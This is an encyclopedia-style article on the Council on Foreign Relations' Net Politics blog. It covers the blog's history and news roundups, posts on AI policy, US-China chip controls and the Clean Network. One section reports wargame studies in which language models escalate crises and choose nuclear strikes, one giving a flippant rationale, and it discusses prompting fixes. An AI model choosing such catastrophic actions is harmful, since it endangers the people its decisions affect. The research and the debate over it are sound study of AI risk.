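# Net Politics, the Council on Foreign Relations blog on cyber and digital policy

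## What Net Politics is and how its weekly news roundup worked

Net Politics is a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) blog about the politics of the internet and digital technology. CFR is a US membership organisation and think tank that publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. CFR says it takes no institutional positions on policy, so the views in a post are its author's. The blog belongs to CFR's Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program, led by Adam Segal. Segal was the blog's lead author when it began in October 2014, and fellows, research staff and outside writers have contributed. Its most regular feature was Cyber Week in Review, a set of short news items that came out on most Fridays until December 2024. Posts have been rare since.

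### The launch

The Council on Foreign Relations dates Segal's first post on *Net Politics* to October 21, 2014. According to its title, the blog would cover cybersecurity, digital trade, privacy and internet governance. Segal described "a new age of conflict in and through cyberspace". Hackers might be able to shut down power, transport and financial networks. US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, was about to grow from 900 people to 5,000, and armed forces elsewhere were developing new weapons without any agreement on how and when to use them. Segal also discussed the data from people's phones and from sensors in cars and buildings. Companies hoped to profit from it, and governments wanted it for purposes that ranged from foiling terrorist plots to crushing dissent.

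The longest passage deals with who should govern the internet. Commentators usually described a "digital cold war" between those who wanted to leave the job spread among companies, engineers, civic groups and governments, and those who wanted states to have a stronger role through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Segal thought this too simple, because many governments changed sides from issue to issue. Some developing countries regarded the existing institutions as illegitimate but did not want to align too closely with China and Russia. Some US allies pressed for change because they feared that the US government could exploit the dominance of American companies. The post does not mention artificial intelligence.

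Segal wanted the blog to offer original analysis, point to good work elsewhere and bring in new writers. He also invited readers to comment. CFR's launch announcement, *New Blog, Net Politics, Decodes Internet Governance and Cybersecurity*, repeats these aims and lists some early topics, including whether the United States could hack into China's power grid and why a recent ITU conference had not turned into a fight over internet governance. It also advertises weekly news roundups and interviews with people such as Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google. Net Politics joined a roster of seventeen CFR blogs.

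The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) lists three posts by Rob Sheldon on US-Japanese cyber cooperation under the byline "Guest Blogger for Net Politics" in October 2013, a year before the blog launched. Before the launch, Segal wrote about cybersecurity on Asia Unbound, CFR's Asia blog. Sheldon's posts probably first ran there too, and CFR probably moved them later.

### What the blog published

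The *Net Politics Archive* of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) held 1,207 posts in June 2026. CFR fellows wrote much of the analysis under their own names. Outsiders and junior authors wrote guest posts, which CFR published under a collective byline, with the real author named in the text. In the autumn of 2020, for example, the blog ran a two-part guest study of how the Chinese telecoms company Huawei had turned to Russia for talent and technology. It also ran posts by Robert K. Knake and David P. Fidler on the Clean Network program, a US government initiative against Chinese technology suppliers. The blog also linked to CFR's longer papers, beginning with its first post, in which Segal linked to a task force report on keeping the internet open.

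Another recurring kind of post announced additions to the Cyber Operations Tracker, CFR's database of publicly known state-sponsored cyber operations. CFR's *Adam Segal Archive* credits the database to Segal and Alex Grigsby. Each post covered one quarter of the year, but some appeared late. The post for the third quarter of 2020 appeared seven weeks after the quarter ended. The post for the first quarter of 2021 appeared almost a year after the quarter ended, on March 23, 2022, and the posts for the next two quarters followed within twelve days. The quarter in a post's title is therefore a better guide to when an operation was carried out than the post's publication date.

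Two pages of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Net Politics Archive* show how the mix changed. One covers February to April 2022, and the other covers March to September 2024.

| Kind of post | February 7 to April 22, 2022 | March 29 to September 6, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| News roundups | 11 | 19 (17 weekly, 2 monthly) |
| Cyber Operations Tracker updates | 3 | 0 |
| Everything else | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 24 | 24 |

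In 2022, Net Politics took about eleven weeks to fill a page of posts, ten of which were articles on particular subjects, such as internet shutdowns in Kazakhstan or Facebook's failures in Ethiopia. Two years later, a page took 23 weeks and included only five articles. By the summer of 2024, the blog consisted mostly of its weekly news roundup. Analysis had fallen from roughly one article a week to one every four or five weeks, well before the blog as a whole went quiet.

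### Cyber Week in Review

The roundup, *Cyber Week in Review*, began within weeks of the blog's launch. Segal signed an edition on November 14, 2014, which may not have been the first (Segal, 2014). It opens with "a quick round-up of this week's technology headlines", a line Segal kept for years. The tone was relaxed, and on the day after Thanksgiving in 2015 Segal apologised for a short edition, citing a "turkey-induced food coma" (Segal, 2015).

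The roundup could include opinion in brief asides. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, numbered the items and began one edition with the aftermath of an attack on Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic. Hangzhou Xiongmai, a Chinese manufacturer, had recalled webcams containing its circuit boards and blamed customers for not changing the default passwords. Segal reported this explanation but undercut it by adding in brackets that the passwords were often unchangeable.

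Segal alone signed the roundup until at least April 14, 2023. By January 2024 Kat Duffy, a senior fellow in the program, was signing it. The byline also included research associate Kyle Fendorf from March 2024 and a second research associate, Zoë Moore, from November (Council on Foreign Relations, 2024). The Council's site lists 179 items for Fendorf, mostly roundups and tracker updates. That is several times the number of 2024 editions with Fendorf in the byline, so Fendorf was probably compiling the roundup while it still went out under a senior colleague's name.

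In 2024 the team produced 43 weekly editions and two monthly ones, which filled a gap between mid-June and early August.

### The edition of October 25, 2024

For example, *Cyber Week in Review* (Duffy and Fendorf, 2024), an edition from the roundup's last months, covers five stories in about a thousand words, with one paragraph for each. A closing line names the program's intern, Maya Schmidt.

The lead story is the National Security Memorandum on AI, in which the Biden administration set rules for AI in defence and intelligence systems. Duffy and Fendorf explain that an earlier memo from the White House budget office covered only unclassified systems. They then summarise the new memorandum, which prohibits some uses of AI, sets requirements for high-impact systems, and treats chip supply chains and the immigration of skilled workers as matters of national security. In one sentence of opinion,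 they call the memorandum and its companion framework "a critical tool" for balancing innovation with rights and democratic values. They warn that the memorandum's future under a Trump administration was unclear, since Trump had promised to repeal Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he did in January 2025.

The next item is a $2 million contract between US Immigration and Customs Enforcement and Paragon Solutions, a spyware vendor. The White House had paused the contract to check that it complied with a 2023 order restricting spyware. Duffy and Fendorf say when the contract was signed, note that Paragon did not have to bid against other firms, and describe its main product, which can extract data from the cloud backups of people's devices. They attribute the criticism that going ahead would damage US credibility to unnamed "civil society groups" and add none of their own.

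The third item, on a Chinese campaign against online puns, is the liveliest and the least urgent. Chinese internet users have long dodged censorship with words that sound like forbidden ones. Duffy and Fendorf describe viral videos from 2009 in which a "grass mud horse", a pun on an obscenity, fought a "river crab", a pun on the official slogan of harmony. They call many of these videos "slyly subversive". They also cite state media and "some experts" for the point that in 2024 the censors seemed to start targeting harmless idioms as well.

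The edition then turns to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which had charged Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast with misleading investors about how the 2020 SolarWinds hack had affected them. Russian-linked hackers had hidden malicious code in a software update that went to thousands of SolarWinds customers. The paragraph is nearly all fact and background, including the largest penalty, $4 million for Unisys. Duffy and Fendorf mistakenly write that the SEC's separate case against SolarWinds was dismissed in July. The judge had dismissed most of the claims but let part of the fraud case continue.

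The last story concerns the UK Competition and Markets Authority, which had opened a full investigation into Google's partnership with the AI company Anthropic. The regulator had closed a similar inquiry into Amazon in September and had until December 19 to decide on Google. Duffy and Fendorf inferred that Google might have deeper ties to Anthropic, and more influence over it, than Amazon did. But on November 19 the regulator cleared the partnership because it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. The outcome is not among the five headlines of the roundup published three days later.

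By a strict count, three of the edition's 34 sentences state the authors' own opinion or inference, and the rest are summary and background. Much of the judgment therefore lies in the choice of stories, which range widely, with two on AI and one each on surveillance, censorship and corporate disclosure. The running text credits no newspaper or reporter, and there is no sign of original reporting. The roundup is useful for seeing what policy specialists were watching in a given week, and the background sentences make it readable years later. A reader who wants the facts of a case needs the memorandum, court ruling or regulator's decision itself.

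### How much of the news was about AI

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Net Politics* page lists eight weekly roundups from October 4 to November 22, 2024, each with five headlines. Of the 40 headlines, 11 concerned AI, with one or two in every edition. Most of the others covered hacking, elections, platform regulation and internet governance.

About half of the AI headlines cover government actions. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a major AI bill, Singapore and the United Kingdom signed an AI safety pact, the US Department of Homeland Security released a framework for responsible AI, and the United States hosted a meeting on AI safety. Others cover AI in election propaganda or companies' products and deals, such as Microsoft's plan to pay publishers for some AI content. No headline in the eight weeks announces a new model or a technical result, so a reader who followed AI only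 through the roundup would have learned very little about what the systems could do.

### From weekly posts to silence

The last roundup is dated December 20, 2024. Its headlines include a congressional AI task force's report and the Supreme Court's decision to hear the TikTok case, and none of them suggests that the roundup was ending.

Six posts followed in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Michael C. Horowitz wrote two in January, on new US chip export rules and on Trump's executive order on AI. Varun Sivaram's post on electricity for data centers appeared in February, as did a last tracker update, for the second quarter of 2024. The blog published nothing more until August 5, when Sebastian Elbaum and Maximilian Hippold wrote about AI in federal agencies. "DoD's AI Balancing Act", by Elbaum and Jonathan Panter, appeared on December 2 (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025).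 Five of the six posts are about AI, a much larger share than in the roundups, but five posts in a year are weak evidence of a new editorial line.

The blog seems to have published nothing after its six posts of 2025, at least up to the end of May 2026. At that time, the second page of its archive still began with the roundup of September 6, 2024, so the 24 places on the first page held everything newer. Fourteen roundups and four articles from the rest of 2024, together with the six posts of 2025, fill those places exactly. The Council on Foreign Relations (2026) has no roundup, tracker update or closing notice among the titled items it published up to July 24, 2026. The blog appears dormant, but no announcement of its end has been found.

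CFR has given no public reason. It wasn't publishing less overall, since its output rose from 846 items in 2024 to 1,004 in 2025. Its editors also still put out a general foreign-policy news digest on most weekdays in 2025. The people behind Net Politics kept writing too. Segal and Duffy contributed to a joint CFR article in January 2026 on the future of AI, and Moore co-wrote one in June on China's platform economy.

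CFR's website now files Net Politics as a series, and much of the short commentary by its fellows is labeled Expert Take. On a July 2026 CFR topic page, a new piece on designing a US regulator for AI, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Duffy, has the label, while older Net Politics posts do not. CFR also applies the label to a November 2024 article on AI priorities by Elbaum and Segal, written when the roundup was still running, so the label does not strictly separate newer commentary from older. An Expert Take, like a fellow's blog post, makes one argument about one event. It does not replace the weekly list of five stories, and CFR's list of 2026 publications shows no other regular digest of cyber and technology policy.

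## Posts on national AI strategies and global AI governance

Net Politics writers made their fullest arguments about AI in posts about governments that had declared AI a priority and then had to build working systems. In three of these posts, one from 2017 and two from 2025, Lorand Laskai wrote about China, Sebastian Elbaum and Maximilian Hippold about US federal agencies, and Elbaum and Jonathan Panter about the Pentagon. The blog gave much less space to rules agreed among states.

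### China's 2017 plan

In July 2017 the Chinese government published its Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. *Beijing's AI Strategy*, a guest post by Laskai from the following month, described the plan as having huge targets and few instructions. Laskai put the size of China's AI industry at about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion). The government wanted it to reach 400 billion yuan by 2025 and 1 trillion ($150 billion) by 2030. The 2025 target implied growth of nearly 60 percent a year for eight years. Laskai considered the lack of detail normal, because Beijing often issues such plans to tell ministries and local officials the leadership's priorities.

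But those officials hardly needed to be told. Shanghai, Tianjin and several ministries already had AI policies, scientists at the two national academies had started large research projects, and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were investing heavily. Laskai therefore saw another motive in a contest between agencies. A new office for carrying out the plan could let the Ministry of Science and Technology regain control of a research agenda that other ministries and the academies had been steering. Laskai thought this could hurt innovation because it would add a layer of bureaucracy and because the ministry's leaders had a record of interfering in research funding for short-term political ends, though Laskai gives no example of such interference.

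The charge of "old-school central planning" refers to the plan's duller measures, which called for officials to build industrial parks for AI companies, push firms in every sector to adopt the technology and redirect education towards it. Laskai considered these more important than the futuristic measures, such as "smart courts" that would streamline a case from evidence to trial, and thought they reflected Beijing's main bet that a central push could gather more resources than any other government could. Laskai expected the more spectacular projects to fall away but thought the plan might still succeed, comparing AI to electricity, which took decades to spread and required a great deal of state money. If AI is similar, a government that pays to spread it through the whole economy may gain more than one that only funds inventions.

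The post's evidence does not fully support its title. By Laskai's account, cities and companies had moved before the central government did, which differs from central planning in the usual sense. Later events fit this account better than the title. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that it classed as frontier systems, and four of them were Chinese. Baidu and Alibaba, both on Laskai's list of heavy investors, made two of the four, and DeepSeek and Zhipu, which did not exist in 2017, made the others. This selection suggests that China had joined the leading countries in AI, although it was not a ranking. It is harder to say how much the plan contributed, since many of the companies and local governments were already spending on AI without it.

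### AI in US federal agencies

Eight years later, Elbaum and Hippold found the opposite problem in Washington, where agencies were doing plenty with AI but coordinating little. Their post, *AI in the Federal Government*, appeared on August 5, 2025, after both the Biden and Trump administrations had told agencies to use more AI. Agencies had spent $831 million on AI-related software contracts in 2023, and by the end of 2024 a federal inventory listed more than 2,100 uses of AI. Elbaum and Hippold thought that count was too high. The Department of Energy, for instance, had entered one AI-assisted word processor three times.

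They then examined the Department of Justice, which reported 240 AI systems serving about 100 to 110 distinct purposes. Fewer than 5 percent of the systems were available across the department, and almost 70 percent belonged to a single bureau. The inventory included 12 license plate readers and nine systems for transcribing audio and video. The FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the firearms bureau and the department's inspector general each used a different plate reader. The systems also did narrow jobs, so an FBI analyst working through the photos, videos and documents in one case might need as many as seven, and would often have to reformat the material by hand to move it between them.

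Elbaum and Hippold recommend that agencies buy and deploy AI quickly enough to keep up with the technology. The process should let the whole organisation see what it already owns and keep adjusting systems as new data arrives. They also recommend that agencies redesign whole workflows instead of adding a tool for each task.

The
count of overlapping systems is the best part of the post, but Elbaum and Hippold never measure how much money the overlap costs or how many delays and mistakes it causes. They also generalise from one department to the whole federal government. They treat the separation between bureaus almost entirely as an obstacle and don't discuss privacy, though that separation may protect people as well as slow investigators down when the data consists of license plates and faces.

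Adoption has since sped up but has not spread very far. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that a few large agencies still accounted for most of the use. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* reports that the number of AI contracts rose from 472 in 2022 to 1,743 in 2026, while the number of agencies holding them rose only from 17 to 28, out of 441. Brookings also attributes $90 billion of AI contract spending to the Department of Defense. That is so far above the $831 million in the Net Politics post that the two figures almost certainly count different things.

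An earlier post by Michael C. Horowitz, *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* (January 24, 2025), covered the rules for this adoption and explained the order Trump had signed the day before. Trump had already repealed Biden's 2023 order on AI, but Horowitz noted that the repeal itself changed little because agencies had essentially finished the tasks in it. A set of memos from the White House budget office on how agencies should buy AI and manage its risks mattered more, and Trump's order gave the office sixty days to revise them. Horowitz saw three possibilities: the administration could keep the parts of Biden's policy that supported American leadership and cut the rest, start over, or repeal the rules without replacing them and leave each agency to decide its own approach. He also described a 180-day review of Biden-era measures, but the 180 days were the deadline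 for a new AI action plan, which the White House published in July.

Horowitz was right that the budget office's memos were worth watching. The new ones, issued in April 2025, came closest to the first possibility. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, describes a shift from Biden's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI to a single "high-impact" category, and warns that agencies may protect people unevenly. Elbaum and Hippold left out this kind of fragmentation.

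The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists a later order, from December 2025, that sought a "minimally burdensome" national framework in response to state AI laws. In June 2026 Trump signed another, on AI and cybersecurity, with a thirty-day review period. A draft he nearly signed in May had allowed ninety days. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a commentary for CFR, Ferren saw the administration as trying to keep its deregulatory approach while dealing with new cyber risks from powerful AI. This turn would have been hard to predict in an explainer written in the administration's first week, and Horowitz said that the order's practical effect was not yet clear.

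### Two ways to misjudge military AI

The blog's newest post is *DoD’s AI Balancing Act* (December 2, 2025), by Elbaum and Panter. They argue that if the US Department of Defense expects too much of AI, it may grow overconfident and build weaknesses into its forces, but if it expects too little, opponents who adapt faster may gain a decisive advantage.

Elbaum and Panter take their examples of excessive optimism from companies competing for defence contracts, some of which have marketed language models as immediate replacements for human intelligence analysts. They object that the models still produce made-up facts, that the department often lacks the large, clean and secure datasets needed for training, and that nobody can yet check and explain a model's output well enough for battlefield use. They also doubt that enough data exists to justify much trust in an autonomous air-defence network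 larger than Israel's Iron Dome. They do not name the companies behind the most inflated claims.

They recommend that the department build its own technical team to test vendors' claims independently, introduce systems in phases while continuously assessing their performance, and train senior officials and program managers to judge the technology. All three steps would be equally sensible if the warnings about AI were correct.

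Elbaum and Panter call some of those warnings "overblown". Their main example is a group of experiments in which language models escalated simulated crises, and they respond with their own experiment.

### The escalation experiments

The best known of these experiments is a wargame in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Copies of one language model ran eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, each copy picked from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A second model then described the consequences, which all the nations saw before the next turn. The researchers scored each action from -2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. They ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with no conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack.

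All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In some games, scores jumped by more than 50 percent in a single turn. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per game in the neutral scenario, or 0.21 percent of its actions. GPT-4-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, averaged about 20 and once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its explanation for an attack.

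Elbaum and Panter write that the models' escalation "often" ended in nuclear use, which is fair for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Base but wrong for GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and warned that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results.

A second study, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), used separate questions instead of a continuing game. It tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios, varying the countries involved to produce more than 66,000 questions. Three models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama, recommended significantly more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also tended to recommend more forceful action to the United States and the United Kingdom than to Russia and China. Several of the researchers worked for Scale AI, one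 of the defence vendors that Elbaum and Panter name in their post, so warnings about these models do not come only from opponents of military AI.

The counter-study, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), repeated part of the wargame with a small model, Mistral-7B, in the neutral scenario only. It tested two kinds of change that any user could make: lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. One addition summarised research on escalation. Another asked the model to write down privately how it would balance its objectives against the risk of a bad reaction, and a third asked it to write about strategies for de-escalation. Each version ran ten times.

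| Version of the game | Average escalation score per nation | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | -38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | -48% |
| Summary of escalation research | under 1 point lower | -8% |
| Reflection on objectives and risk | 4.61 | -28% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | -57% |

These changes took little effort but had large effects, which shows that a model's behaviour in a wargame depends heavily on how it is set up. The escalation in the original study is therefore not a fixed property of language models. Giving the model knowledge about escalation was the least effective change and barely helped, while telling it to think about de-escalation helped a lot.

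Elbaum and Panter go further and conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. The changes reduced escalation but didn't stop it. With the de-escalation prompt, the average score on the last day was 6.5, against 11.1 at baseline. Nuclear attacks fell to zero, but from a low baseline of 0.08 per nation, or about six attacks across all ten games. Ten games without an attack are still consistent with a true risk as high as one game in four.

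The choice of model is also a problem. Elbaum and Panter call Mistral-7B a "hard test" because they expected a small model with little safety training to escalate more than the ones in the original study. But it apparently escalated less, with a baseline score of 6.37 compared with 9.78 for GPT-4 and 20.87 for GPT-3.5 in the same scenario, if the two teams calculated their averages in the same way. And because one model played all eight nations, they all received the calming instruction at once. In a real crisis only one side would have it, and the other side might exploit the restraint. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that the experiment didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a low score could reflect good judgment or passivity.

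The 2025 benchmark already gave some reason to doubt that low temperature would be enough. As Elbaum and Panter themselves note, it used a temperature of 0 throughout, and the models still differed widely.

Two studies published after the post used much newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a built-in accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of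 its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines.

In the other study, the 2026 benchmark with the four Chinese models, Jensen and colleagues asked each of the eight models 9,514 questions about nuclear policy five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For three of the eight models, sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear threats and use, by at most 8.3 percentage points.

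The two sets of results probably differ so much because of the format. Elbaum and Panter's models answered a single question with nothing at stake, while Payne's had to beat an opponent over many turns. Both studies support Elbaum and Panter's point that context changes what a model does, but context can also make a model more aggressive, and it affects some models much more than others. Payne's results also weaken Elbaum and Panter's hope, expressed in both the paper and the post, that more sophisticated models would be easier to keep in check. Payne did not try their de-escalation prompt, so whether it would work on these models is unknown.

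The underlying disagreement is about what counts as safe enough. Elbaum and Panter look mainly at averages, and by that standard their fixes work. The position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) focuses on rare catastrophes and argues that no method exists for verifying that an advanced model will not cause one. A 57 percent cut in an average score does not rule out such a catastrophe. "Unproven" would have been a fairer description of the warnings than "overblown", and it also applies to the counter-study.

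According to the defence policy outlet War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 requires the adoption of frontier models within 30 days of release and created a board that can waive testing requirements unless they are set in law. The strategy fits poorly with the independent vetting and gradual deployment that Elbaum and Panter had recommended a month earlier.

### International AI governance

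Net Politics covered international AI governance mainly in short roundup items, at least towards the end. None of the eleven newest posts on Segal's blog is mainly about the United Nations, the G7 or the AI summits. Items on subjects such as the Singapore-UK safety pact and the San Francisco meeting of a new network of national AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) had little space for opinions on what governments should agree to.

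The last paragraph of Horowitz's post on the Trump order comes closest to a proposal. Horowitz noted that the order did not mention the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in the Commerce Department to work with companies and guard against misuse such as the design of biological weapons. Citing recent research, Horowitz suggested strengthening the institute and making it the focal point for work on frontier AI with companies and allied governments. Horowitz did not explain what the allies would do together or why they would accept American leadership. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

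The UN took a broader approach. Its High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members served in a personal capacity, published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) recounts how two of the report's recommendations became institutions a year later: an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance among governments. The first dialogue took place in Geneva in the summer of 2026. Wyckoff's *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), which reported on a discussion of that summer's summits, found that the UN forum was making progress while China worked towards an alternative set of institutions. Participants in the discussion generally agreed that the world needed independent testing of AI beyond what the safety institutes could offer.

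CFR covered this process, but outside Net Politics. Oweke wrote about the Global Dialogue in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* as a CFR research fellow. Oweke had previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

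## Posts on US-China technology rivalry and export controls

Export controls are government rules that forbid companies to sell certain goods or technology abroad, or that require a licence for the sale. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls discussed here. The first Trump administration used them against particular companies. In May 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without permission. The Biden administration used them to restrict a whole technology. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls* dates the first round to October 7, 2022, when BIS restricted China's access to high-end chips for training AI and to the equipment for making them. BIS closed loopholes in October 2023, added a third round in December 2024 and extended its licensing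 system to the whole world in January 2025. Net Politics writers covered the last two steps closely, but the blog's argument over how far to shut China out had begun earlier, with phone networks.

### The Clean Network exchange

On August 5, 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo expanded the Clean Network program to protect Americans' data from "untrusted vendors" (The Wire China, 2020). The program had begun in April as a plan to secure 5G connections for US diplomatic buildings. Pompeo added telecoms carriers, app stores, apps, cloud computing and undersea cables. The State Department said more than thirty countries were taking part.

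In *What’s Wrong With the Clean Network Initiative?* (September 30, 2020), Robert K. Knake objected that China could not join the initiative on any terms. He thought the campaign to keep Huawei out of allied 5G networks was justified, but found the rest "more rhetorical than real". He also disliked the word "clean" because it resembled the language Beijing used to justify censorship.

Knake instead wanted a "digital trade zone", which he had proposed in a longer report published that week. Members would promise not to censor traffic, to protect privacy under shared rules and to cooperate against cross-border cybercrime. In return, data would move freely among them, and they would buy their hardware and software from one another. Any country could join if it made the same promises. Knake expected China to refuse at first, but thought the zone might grow into a market too large for Beijing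 to ignore. The zone would also create a dilemma for Chinese intelligence. China would have to sell inside the zone to plant malicious equipment in the systems of US allies, but it could sell there only if it gave up such practices.

The proposal's weak point is that China, as Knake himself admits, was unlikely to make the commitments, "much less adhere to them". If China stayed out, the zone would exclude it in practice, as the Clean Network did. If China joined and cheated, the other members would need a way to catch it, and Knake doesn't describe one. The democracies weren't ready to agree among themselves either. In July 2020 the European Union's highest court had struck down the main agreement for sending personal data to the United States, because of American surveillance. Still, an open rule has one advantage over a campaign against a named country, which is that governments that trade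 heavily with China could sign up to it without declaring themselves Beijing's opponents.

Five days after Knake's post, David P. Fidler's *The Clean Network Program* (October 5, 2020) compared the program with the "Long Telegram" of 1946, in which George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, warned Washington about the nature of Soviet power. Kennan had described a far-flung apparatus of influence run by people highly skilled in underground methods. Fidler suggested replacing "underground" with "cyber" and the Soviet Union with China. He thought the program rested on a belief that China's digital power had enabled its repression at home and aggression abroad, and that democracies therefore had to change how they built and used technology.

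Fidler had reservations about the program. He cited the cyber policy scholar Jason Healey's complaint that it made the United States look more afraid of China than committed to an open internet. He also recalled Kennan's advice that the country needed a positive vision to offer others and a healthy society at home. Fidler saw little sign of either, but he suspected that hostility to China might be the only basis for cyber policy that Americans could still agree on.

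Knake and Fidler had both given up on a single open internet for the whole world. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Should Create a Digital Trade Zone to Counter China*, Knake's report urged Washington to stop promoting one and to preserve an open internet among democracies. The two writers disagreed about the purpose of pressure on China. Knake wanted to change Beijing's behaviour, so he saw no sense in a policy that offered China no reward for changing. Fidler was describing containment, which does not need the adversary's consent. They also differed about what was politically possible. Knake's plan required Congress and US allies to accept obligations themselves, and Fidler's remarks on American politics give good reason to doubt that they would.

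Fidler leaves out a limit of the Cold War comparison. The United States had little trade with the Soviet Union to lose in 1946, but by 2020 American companies were selling chips to China and assembling phones there, so containing China costs the United States much more. The comparison nonetheless appealed to the program's leader, Under Secretary of State Keith Krach, who reposted the piece on a personal website. Knake's idea lasted longer inside CFR. A Council on Foreign Relations (2022) task force made a "trusted, protected internet coalition" its first recommendation.

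### Huawei in Russia

Lauren Dudley, a CFR research associate, reported in *Part One* (October 12, 2020) that the chief executive of Huawei, the main target of US pressure, expected US restrictions to cost the company $30 billion in revenue over two years. Huawei had lost access to Google's version of Android and its apps, so it turned to Russian engineers to help build a replacement operating system and to Russian companies such as Yandex for apps. Huawei's sales in Russia had grown by an average of 51 percent a year since 2014.

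In *Part Two* (October 28, 2020), Dudley reported that Huawei was cutting its research staff in Australia by about 80 percent while planning to triple its staff in Russia. As leading American universities broke off research ties with Huawei, the company signed agreements with Russian ones. Dudley thought this research foundation was unlikely to "crack anytime soon". In *Part Three*, published after the US election, Dudley warned that the partnership could spread surveillance technology and split the world's technical standards, and advised the incoming Biden administration to watch it closely because Washington could do little to stop it.

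Huawei's position in Russia weakened within eighteen months. In April 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Russian Life's *Huawei Slinks Out* (2022) reported that Huawei was cancelling outstanding orders in Russia and furloughing its staff there, as Western governments threatened to punish China for helping Moscow. Dudley had shown convincingly that restrictions push a company towards other partners, but she underestimated how much the threat of further restrictions could affect its business with those partners.

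### "Silicon Showdown" and the new map of chipmaking

In *Silicon Showdown*, posted on December 4, 2024, Tobias Feakin, formerly Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs and critical technology, linked the fight over 5G to the supply of chips. Feakin gave the Clean Network more credit than Knake had, and called the US role in it decisive. But he wrote that the 5G fight also exposed a deeper problem, which was that Washington was asking allies to reject Huawei without having an American supplier to offer them. In his account, policymakers concluded that they had to secure the supply of chips before the same thing happened again.

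Just after BIS announced its third round of controls, Feakin surveyed how controls and subsidies together had affected the industry. The new round targeted 140 Chinese companies and restricted 24 categories of chipmaking equipment, three software programs and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The main American subsidies came from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

| Place | Feakin's evidence of a shift |
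|---|---|
| United States | Projected to reach 28 percent of advanced chipmaking by 2032; Samsung is spending $17 billion on a plant in Texas, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is expanding in Arizona |
| Japan | TSMC is investing more than $20 billion in two plants; the government has a $65 billion plan for chips and AI |
| India | $15 billion for three plants, mostly for older types of chip |
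| European Union | A €43 billion program to raise its share of world production from 10 to 20 percent by 2030 |
| Vietnam, Malaysia, Singapore | Growing centres for assembling and testing chips |

China had spent more than $150 billion since 2014 but made only 16 percent of the chips it needed; its goal was 70 percent by 2025. The memory maker YMTC laid off a tenth of its workforce after it lost Apple as a customer. Feakin expected China to remain five to ten years behind in the most advanced manufacturing.

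The figures show the industry spreading out, but they are poor evidence that export controls caused this. TSMC announced its Arizona project in May 2020 and Samsung its Texas plant in November 2021, before the first chip controls and the CHIPS Act. Many of the other entries are subsidies, and several are targets that governments had yet to meet. China set its 70 percent goal in 2015 and was already far short of it when the controls began. The layoffs at YMTC are better evidence because Feakin can trace the harm from a US restriction to a lost customer.

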